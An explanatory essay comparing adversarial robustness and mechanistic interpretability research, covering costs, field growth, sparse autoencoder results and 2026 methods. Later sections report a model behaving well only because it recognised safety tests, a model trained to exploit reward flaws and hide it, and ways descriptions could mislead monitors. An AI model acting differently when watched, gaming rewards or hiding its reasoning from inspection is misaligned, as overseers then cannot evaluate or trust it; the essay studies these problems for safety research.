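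The computing is affordable at this scale. By the accounting in the 2024 scaling study by Bartoldson and colleagues, an attack step costs about two forward passes and an ordinary training step about three. Training against seven-step PGD therefore costs

7 × 2 + 3 = 17

forward passes for each image, nearly six times as much as ordinary training. For a WideResNet-28-10, which has 36 million weights, 100 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set come to about 9 × 10¹⁷ operations. One H100 chip would take about 35 minutes at the speed that study assumed. A free chip is far slower, and a real project means training many networks, but a student with access to a university's computers could manage it. The 2024 record took about 1,600 times as many operations.

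Adversarial robustness has a much clearer test of success than interpretability, but also a less forgiving one. AutoAttack gives a new defence a score that anyone can compare with the leaderboard. Several quite different methods score within a point of one another when networks are trained only on the original images, so a beginner's idea will probably score in the same range or lower. If an adaptive attack then breaks the defence, months of work may have produced nothing publishable.

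Attacking someone else's defence takes fewer resources, because the inventors have often released a trained network. In February 2020 Carlini wrote that he and three colleagues had spent two months breaking thirteen defences, or about five days on each. They were experts, so a beginner would take longer. But anyone can check that an attack worked, because the altered images must stay within the allowed amount of change and the network must get them wrong. Such work is less novel, though, since the thirteen defences had failed in familiar ways and by 2025 Carlini and others were trying to automate such attacks.

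| | Small interpretability project | New defence | Attack on a published defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical question | What inside the model produces this behaviour? | Does this change make the network more robust? | Is this defence as robust as reported? |
| Computing | A free online notebook | Affordable for one network, enormous for a record | Little, if the trained network is public |
| Time to a first result | One to five days, after up to a month of basics | Perhaps six months for a full defence | About five days for experts |
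| Test of success | Experiments that could disprove the explanation, with no common score | AutoAttack, then an adaptive attack | Accuracy falls within the same budget |
| Likely novelty | Small, but many models and behaviours remain unexamined | Low, unless it beats many similar methods | Low, because the same faults recur |

The times in the table exaggerate the difference, because they compare a five-day practice project with a six-month defence meant for publication. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that people new to interpretability often produce a paper for a leading conference after three or four months of supervised work, which is only a little faster than six months.

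Robustness has quick exercises too. Athalye's code alters a picture of a cat in 100 steps so that a classifier labels it "guacamole", with no training required, but the result of that experiment is already well known. A beginner in interpretability could move from exercises to small unanswered questions without much change in method, and could publish a careful negative result as a blog post. Someone building a defence usually found out only near the end of the project whether there was anything to publish.

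### How interpretability advertised its open problems

The invitation to newcomers began with work on image classifiers, the same kind of network that robustness researchers were attacking. In 2020 Chris Olah's team at OpenAI published *Zoom In*, which *A Technical Primer on Mechanistic Interpretability* treats as a foundation of the field. Olah's team made three claims, which they called speculative:

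- Networks are built from features, such as a curve or a dog's ear, and each feature corresponds to a direction in the activations.
- The weights connect features into circuits, which people can study and understand.
- Similar features and circuits appear in different networks.

Anyone could test these claims by choosing a neuron, finding the pictures that activated it most and working out what they had in common. A typical network has thousands of neurons, and nobody had looked at most of them.

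At the end of 2022, Nanda published *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a list grouped by subject, including toy language models, circuits in real ones, and networks trained on simple algorithms. A volunteer then put the problems into a *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability* so that people could look for a project, find collaborators and avoid repeating one another's work. Nanda also gave a talk, *Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, and told the audience it was partly an advertisement for the list.

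Free tools and lessons made the problems easier to attempt. TransformerLens, a software library, lets people read and change a language model's activations with a few lines of code. A set of coding tutorials called ARENA teaches the main techniques. Google DeepMind also trained and released a large collection of sparse autoencoders, which try to separate a model's activations into recognisable concepts. Nanda said training them took about as much computing as training GPT-3 and about 20 petabytes of storage. A student could then use the trained autoencoders on an ordinary computer, much as a student can attack a defence that someone else trained.

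These materials were easiest to find for people who already followed AI safety. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a review from April 2024, notes that the most accessible introductions were still scattered across blogs and lists. In January 2025, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues published a fuller guide to unsolved questions, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. According to its online summary, it had about 30 contributors from 18 organisations.

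Robustness also had good public materials, including Carlini's reading guide, the 2019 guide to testing defences and, from October 2020, RobustBench. These mostly taught people how to test a defence and avoid known mistakes, and a beginner who read the guides carefully would have learned that most new defences fail. Nanda's list, by contrast, gave beginners 200 things to try.

### How many people came?

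When 80,000 Hours interviewed Nanda in 2025, the host estimated that interpretability had grown in five years from a handful of people to potentially hundreds. Staff numbers are consistent with this. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 70 technical AI safety organisations with an estimated 645 full-time staff. The ten organisations labelled "interpretability" employ 122 of these staff, or 19%, and six of the ten were founded in 2024.

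The 19% figure is a rough estimate. The list counts all 40 of Anthropic's safety staff under interpretability, although many work on other things. It puts Google DeepMind's safety staff under a miscellaneous heading, although some of them work on interpretability. The list has no heading for adversarial robustness.

Interpretability's share was larger among people just entering the field. MATS, the training programme that lists Carlini as a mentor, accepted 63 of 429 applicants for the winter of 2023–24. According to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, 52% of participants' final presentations were on some kind of interpretability and 37% were on mechanistic interpretability. Interpretability took up the whole first day of a two-day symposium.

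The organisers thought this was too much and planned to reduce interpretability from 44% of participants' research that winter to 35% in the summer of 2024, even though it was still the most popular subject among applicants and would-be mentors. For the following winter, 87 researchers offered to be mentors and asked for a total of 223 participants, but MATS expected to accept only about 80 participants. Filan and Kidd's *MATS Mentor Selection* reports that relatively few of the interpretability researchers were chosen as mentors. MATS says the change was deliberate, so a smaller share from 2024 onwards doesn't show that newcomers had lost interest.

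Later figures are less detailed by subject. For summer 2026, MATS (2026) counted about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers, but sorted them into broad tracks such as "empirical" and "theory". According to the same analysis, interpretability mentors gave a lot of weight to mathematics and research skills when choosing people. Anyone could still start alone with a free notebook, but only about one in 18 applicants to the programme as a whole got an offer.

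A 2026 count used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers accepted at the ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences since 2019. The model classed 2,328 of them as AI safety, including 657 on interpretability and 298 on adversarial robustness. Robustness was the largest safety subject from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023.

However, this count leaves out much of robustness research. Carlini's 2020 estimate of 50 to 100 defence papers submitted to each of these conferences comes to 150 to 300 in total. At their usual acceptance rate of 20% to 30%, the conferences would have accepted between 30 and 90 of them. The model classified only 26 papers from 2020 as safety papers of any kind, so it must have put many of the defence papers, and probably most, in other categories.

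Robustness researchers were submitting hundreds of papers a year on defences alone when perhaps a handful of people worked on mechanistic interpretability. Many of these robustness researchers probably saw their work as computer security or ordinary machine learning. Far fewer people came for AI safety, and interpretability became the largest subject within that field.

Most newcomers to interpretability probably didn't give up robustness research to work on it. MATS asked its participants in the winter of 2023–24 what they would have done without the programme. The most common answers were independent safety research without a mentor (24%) and a job at a technology company outside AI safety (21%). MATS didn't ask about robustness, but the answers suggest that participants were more often choosing their first subject in safety than leaving an old one.

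### Mentors, money and prestige

A few people did a lot to bring newcomers in. By 2025 Nanda had supervised about 50 junior researchers, including ten of the 63 MATS participants in the winter of 2023–24. One of them was Joseph Bloom, who had maintained the free software TransformerLens. According to MATS, he now leads a team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

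Mentors can't be the whole explanation, because MATS had more offers to mentor from interpretability researchers than it wanted. But they probably made the growth self-reinforcing, since people who had recently learned the subject could soon teach it. Nanda advises beginners to write to the junior researchers who lead papers, because they have more time than famous researchers.

General funding for AI safety explains less. MATS participants in the winter of 2023–24 could get $4,800 a month whatever they studied. The *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* offers $5,000 a month plus $8,000 a month for computing, again without favouring interpretability. That computing budget would easily pay for a small robustness project, so cost can't be keeping its participants away from the subject. Some money did go specifically to interpretability. Goodfire, a startup founded in 2024, raised $50 million to build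 products based on it, and Nanda was baffled that the company could do so without a product.

Well-known laboratories also gave the subject prestige. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had interpretability teams, and beginners could hope to join one. Olah's earlier work may help explain the interest that MATS saw in 2023. Nanda recalls that it changed his mind about whether anyone could understand a neural network at all. A call for more interpretability work from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came later, in an April 2025 essay that AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of the field, describes.

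### The appeal of the problem

Nanda calls interpretability "an enormous nerd snipe", meaning a problem so interesting that technical people can't leave it alone. He also thinks interpretability researchers present their work better than most safety researchers do. One popular demonstration was Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's chatbot that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge because researchers had amplified one concept inside the model. Few people asked Nanda whether a simple written instruction would have had the same effect.

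Robustness also had a striking demonstration, a picture of a cat that a network classified as guacamole. But it showed a network failing, and after several years of research networks still failed. Golden Gate Claude made it look as if researchers were starting to understand and control a network.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* lists a strong safety motivation among the field's distinguishing features. Interpretability researchers hoped to look inside a model and find out whether it was deceiving people. Research on small changes to CIFAR-10 pictures had a much less direct link to that kind of danger, and Gilmer and colleagues had questioned whether it was relevant even to ordinary security. For someone worried about advanced AI, this difference may have mattered more than the resources needed for a first experiment.

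### Did commercial usefulness matter?

In a forum debate among people interested in AI safety, the original poster argued that interpretability was coming to dominate the field because it could also help companies build more capable models. The poster compared this with NASA, whose work overlapped with military missile programmes. Someone replied that the military had gained less from that overlap than the comparison implied, because less than half of the Apollo budget went on launch vehicles and NASA tended to adapt existing military rockets.

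The main objection was that interpretability hadn't been very useful commercially. One participant didn't think anyone had yet used it to make a major improvement in capabilities that wouldn't have happened otherwise. On this view, people chose interpretability because they could make progress on well-defined projects and see results quickly. Many other approaches to alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) were "utterly soul grinding" by comparison. This closely matches Nanda's description of a first project.

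Another participant replied that Olah's work had shaped how many researchers think about neural networks and had probably helped them build better ones. But a single company can't easily profit from such widespread benefits, so they are a weak reason for it to fund the research.

Another version of the commercial argument is that interpretability teaches the skills of a machine-learning engineer, so someone who leaves safety research can get a well-paid job. Companies also know how to judge this kind of work when they hire. Others in the debate accepted that beginners might think this way, but doubted that Google DeepMind hired interpretability researchers in the hope of moving them to other work. One asked whether people who already liked engineering might instead be choosing the part of safety research most like engineering.

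Career value may explain why beginners preferred interpretability to more philosophical safety research. It does little to explain why they preferred it to robustness, because training and attacking image classifiers teaches many of the same skills. Quick feedback also explains little, since attacking a published defence gives quick results too. Interpretability's advantages over robustness were that it had more small unanswered questions and was more directly connected to the dangers that had brought these people into the field.

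None of this comes from a survey of newcomers. The participants in the debate were mostly explaining other people's choices. Nanda has an obvious stake in interpretability, although he used the interview partly to warn that the field was oversubscribed.

### Was safety research too concentrated?

Some people thought too many newcomers were making the same choice. One defender of robustness research worried that AI safety was focusing on a few subjects, mainly interpretability and ways of supervising very capable models, which couldn't absorb everyone if the field grew to 10,000 people. The defender asked for no more than 5% or 10% of the work by safety-focused researchers to be on robustness. Robustness makes up 13% of safety papers in the conference count, but that count includes many authors with no known link to a safety organisation or funder.

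Several participants in the forum debate compared interpretability to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. They accepted that the work was real progress, but wanted more people to try problems with no obvious first step. Their criticism applies to the same qualities that made interpretability attractive, since short projects and visible results draw beginners to a subject whether or not they are most needed there.

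By 2025 Nanda largely agreed. In his summary of their interview, Wiblin lists reasons why interpretability is "probably too popular relative to other alignment research". Nanda said people with no strong preference should probably choose a more neglected subject, and named adversarial robustness as one that got too little discussion. But he didn't think researchers were interchangeable. He expected to be much less effective in another field, because quick feedback motivates him and he finds interpretability's problems beautiful.

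Beginners can change subjects later. Cody Rushing, whom Nanda supervised at MATS, now works full time at Redwood Research on limiting the harm from untrustworthy models. Nanda recommends learning some interpretability even to people struggling to get into other parts of AI safety, because the lessons are good and the technical skills carry over.

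## Did interpretability's frontier stay open?

Interpretability always had open questions, but it also slowed down. By 2025, some of its leading researchers had given up on fully reverse-engineering large models, and a method that had taken up much of the field's effort was performing worse than far simpler ones in practical tests. Newer methods have since produced striking results, but researchers still disagree about how to check them.

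### Nanda's change of mind

In his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda recalled studying a tiny network's weights to work out how it did modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. The network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms. Results like this made him hope that people could understand everything important in a large model. He now thinks this "hasn't really panned out", because large models are too messy. In his view, interpretability has gone from a low chance of being an incredibly big deal to a high chance of being a "medium big deal". He no longer expects it to guarantee that a model isn't deceiving people, although he doubts that anything else could either.

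In December 2025 his team explained its change of direction in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team now judges its work by proxy tasks, measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a goal nobody can test yet. If the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when they are tested, the proxy task is to stop a current model from doing so. The team tries the simplest methods first and aims to spend about two weeks on open-ended exploration before looking for a task that could confirm the findings.

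Its main example came from Anthropic. In safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had misbehaved 0% of the time, but only because it had become good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user, and subtracted it while the model worked. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. Nanda's happy-and-sad exercise for beginners uses the same arithmetic, and more elaborate methods did no better. Subtracting the vector could also have caused misbehaviour directly, but Nanda's team thinks this is unlikely.

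The new approach made some beginners' projects less attractive. The team no longer considers GPT-2 Small a good default subject, because its quirks may not carry over to modern models, and expects a stronger justification for studying it. The team sees more opportunity in newer models that reason at length before answering, on which standard techniques often fail.

### How sparse autoencoders work

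The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so looking at neurons one by one can be misleading. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features chosen from a large learned set:

z = f(Wx + b)  and  x̂ = Vz + c

Here x stands for the activations, z for the strengths of the features and x̂ for the reconstructed activations. The function f sets weak features to zero. Training adjusts W, V, b and c so that x̂ stays close to x while most entries of z are zero. One autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 model has about 131,000 features, of which roughly 114 are active at a time. Researchers look at the text that activates a feature and give the feature a label, such as "mentions of living rooms".

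Nobody has a list of the concepts a model uses, so researchers can't check an autoencoder's features against one. They mostly compared autoencoders by how accurately each reconstructed the model's activations with a given number of active features. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, Nanda said he didn't think he had learned much from this work in the first half of 2024.

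### A comparison with simpler methods

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, including senior author Nanda, tested whether autoencoders help with a practical task. They trained probes on 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. Probes are small classifiers that use a model's activations to answer such questions.

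An ordinary probe used the raw activations at the end of the text. An autoencoder probe used only the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. If these features matched real concepts, the autoencoder probe should have been less likely to learn irrelevant patterns, especially from poor data.

For each dataset, the researchers picked whichever of five ordinary methods did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data. They then repeated this with autoencoder probes added to the choices. With plenty of good data, an autoencoder probe did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Adding autoencoder probes gave no meaningful average improvement when training examples were scarce, even with as few as two, or when the numbers of "yes" and "no" examples were very unequal. Autoencoder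 probes did no better than an ordinary linear probe when some of the training labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts.

One feature separated English sentences that mentioned a living room from those that didn't with a score of 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64. The feature responded to the English phrase but not to the French one.

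An earlier study had found a small advantage for autoencoders, using probes that drew on the whole text. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried such probes, and their result depended heavily on what they compared the autoencoders with.

| Comparison | Share of datasets where the autoencoder probe won |
|---|---|
| Both probes use only the end of the text | 2.2% |
| Only the autoencoder probe uses the whole text | 19.6% |
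| Both kinds of probe may use the whole text | 8.7% |

An interpretability method looks better than it is when compared with a weak alternative, much as a defence does when tested against a weak attack. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results repeatedly misled the researchers until they looked hard for a strong alternative.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, on Nanda's team, found much the same when they tried to detect harmful requests hidden by jailbreaks. They trained probes on four jailbreaks and tested them on two new ones. A linear probe was nearly perfect even on the new ones. A probe using about 20 autoencoder features fitted the training prompts but did clearly worse on the new jailbreaks, and further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. The comparison slightly favoured the linear probe, because the team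 had used autoencoders to find and remove misleading patterns in the data. The team then made autoencoder research a lower priority.

These tests all began with a known concept. Nanda says autoencoders are "actually pretty great" when researchers don't know what they are looking for and need ideas about why a model did something.

### What lacked an agreed test

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* shows that the difficulty went well beyond autoencoders. Sharkey and colleagues write that researchers have commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions, and that a true explanation of a network's parts is often hard to tell from a merely plausible one.

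Researchers can check an explanation of part of a network in several ways. They can use it to predict when that part will become active, or replace the part with a handmade version, as one team did with a curve detector. The most demanding check is to use the explanation for a practical task and outperform other methods. Few studies had tried this on tasks that weren't chosen to suit the method, and their results were inconsistent.

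Researchers also had no agreed set of networks to study, unlike geneticists, who had agreed on fruit flies. A good choice would be cheap, open, typical of other models and easy to retrain from scratch. Popular networks such as GPT-2 have only some of these qualities. Teams without a common subject have more trouble checking their explanations against each other's. Sharkey and colleagues also accept that complete reverse-engineering may fail because a large model has too many parts, or parts too complicated for anyone to use.

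### Would a shared score have revealed the problem sooner?

Robustness research may have looked stuck partly because everyone could see its scores. A field without a common score can keep publishing new findings, each with its own evidence, so its frontier can look open for longer. The history of robustness research offers some support for this, because teams tested their own defences before AutoAttack, and many apparent advances later failed.

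But autoencoder research did have common measures, and they hid the problem. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight autoencoder designs released between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs had generally improved reconstruction, but the improvement in probing was too small to distinguish from chance. A shared score can reveal a stall only if it measures what people want. RobustBench comes closer to this because it measures accuracy under attack, which is the stated goal, though some researchers doubt that the goal matters.

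Interpretability also has benchmarks that test more than reconstruction. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) describes four.

| Benchmark | What it tests |
|---|---|
| MIB | Whether a method finds the parts of a model that cause a behaviour |
| AxBench | How well a method steers a model towards a chosen concept |
| RAVEL | Whether a method finds where a model represents a concept, checked by swapping activations between inputs |
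| SAEBench | How well sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations and do practical tasks |

These tests measure different things, so they don't combine into a single ranking. Barez and colleagues conclude that the field still has no widely accepted standard, and count this among its most pressing problems. They propose judging every method on five criteria, including whether it gives the same answer when repeated and whether its explanations help people predict what a model will do. They admit that this would take a lot of resources and that any pass mark would be somewhat arbitrary.

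Researchers also noticed the trouble with autoencoders without a single leaderboard. Nanda's team changed course in 2025, within two years of the earliest of the eight designs, after its own tests and several outside studies had found similar problems. In robustness, the best CIFAR-10 score without added images had been almost flat for three years when Carlini told his audience that the field had plateaued. So a shared score makes a stall easier to prove, but it may not make people act any sooner.

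### The case for exploring first

Some researchers think that demanding measurable results too early does harm. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* pointed out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories, let alone planned for results within ten years. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 critique, argues that when researchers compete on measured tasks, work survives by beating simpler methods, whether or not it produces understanding.

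Google DeepMind's team partly agrees. It wants some of the field to follow curiosity, but thinks too many people already do so because they enjoy it. The team also describes a project that supports the case for curiosity. Researchers working with Jack Lindsey at Anthropic spent a month or two asking what a chatbot's "assistant" character is, without a clear goal, before they found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent it. They thought of practical tests only after that. Lindsey's group often had early access to new models, though, so it was more likely than most to find something interesting.

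Interpretability research also has practical successes. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a defence from Stanford, credits it with better designs for several kinds of network, including a leading ImageNet classifier in 2013. In the interview, Nanda describes how chess grandmasters learned a new strategic concept that researchers had extracted from AlphaZero, a chess program stronger than any human. Probes also take little enough compute to run every time someone uses a model. But they are weak evidence for the original ambition, because they are older than mechanistic interpretability and don't require understanding the rest of the network.

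### Researchers who kept the ambitious goal

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, argues that complete understanding of models is still worth pursuing because knowledge of how a model works is more likely to hold for later models than a trick that happens to work on a single model.

The essay's main evidence is that circuits have become much simpler. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, the parts that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500. OpenAI has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with circuits of about half a dozen channels and neurons. To check a circuit, the team replaces everything outside it with average values and tests whether the behaviour remains.

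This is a large improvement, but the comparison isn't quite fair because OpenAI trained new models with few connections to make them easier to understand, while the 2022 circuit came from an existing model. The essay also concedes that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding. Researchers therefore use weaker tests, and have little reason to adopt stricter ones, which would make their results look less impressive.

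A commenter on the essay objected that complete understanding is probably impossible. To be certain of even one answer about a model, a person would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in it that could make the answer wrong.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, has a related project. *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post by its new executive director, describes a plan to find explanations of neural networks automatically. A good explanation should let researchers calculate how often a model will solve a certain kind of mathematics problem, without running the model on examples. Researchers could check that calculation against the actual success rate, so this project also has a measurable test. The director gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its main goals in time, and thinks a failure may well become apparent within six to twelve months.

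### New methods in 2026

Natural language autoencoders, one of the most promising methods of 2026, describe activations in English. According to *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), one model writes a description of the activations h and another tries to recover h from the description alone. Training makes the recovered activations point in as nearly the same direction as possible:

maximise cos( reconstruct(describe(h)), h )

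*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that its method detected that a model suspected it was being tested, even though the model never said so. The method also helped an automated auditor diagnose a model that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and to hide doing so. In an earlier version of this exercise, a team using sparse autoencoders finished first, but the teams could search the training data, where suspicious documents were fairly easy to find. The new auditor's success is more impressive because it had no access to training data.

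However, the descriptions sometimes include invented details. Readers can check claims about the conversation against the transcript, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning this way. Denamganaï (2026) proved in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that no reconstruction score can show that the descriptions are reliable enough for oversight. For example, if the first model always wrote "honest" for "deceptive" and the second learned to read it that way, the reconstruction could be perfect, but the English would mislead anyone who read it.

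Denamganaï also tested whether descriptions revealed that a hint in the prompt had caused a model's answer. A linear probe found this information in the activations, but monitors with only the descriptions recovered little of it.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built tests of practical auditing, such as catching a model that has silently made something up. They improved the method by letting it use several layers at once and by reducing its false claims. Scores on every test rose early in training, but longer training sometimes lowered them. Sparse autoencoders had a similar problem, since better reconstruction didn't reliably make them more useful, but this time researchers were testing usefulness within the same year.

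Another 2026 method, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words a model's current activations make it likely to produce, either immediately or later. Barez and colleagues explain that it averages, over many prompts, how much a small change at one layer affects the final layer:

J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)

Researchers get the estimate by multiplying the current activations by J and converting the result into words. They have used the method to study planning and multi-step reasoning, and can also use it to steer a model. It works best in the middle layers, between about 38% and 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. It handles only one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so "photo" might mean photographs or be the start of "photoperiodism".

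### Which field made more progress?

Comparing the two fields can't settle this, because they have no common unit of progress. Nobody can say how many points of robust accuracy equals an explanation of a model's planning. A visible slowdown in adversarial robustness doesn't mean that it achieved less than interpretability, whose progress is hard to measure.

Interpretability researchers were also freer to change their goal. When sparse autoencoders gave disappointing results, Nanda's team turned to other methods and questions, and could still call the work a natural continuation. Someone trying to raise the CIFAR-10 record can change the method but not the test. This freedom accounts for some of interpretability's openness, so not all of that openness is evidence of faster progress on the original problem.

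A robustness score comes from attacks designed to make a network fail, while most interpretability results come from models that aren't hiding anything. Nanda says a probe's 99.9% success at detecting harmful requests should impress people less than it does, because attackers have had little opportunity to defeat such probes. Barez and colleagues warn that capable models might learn to hide information from the tools used to inspect them.
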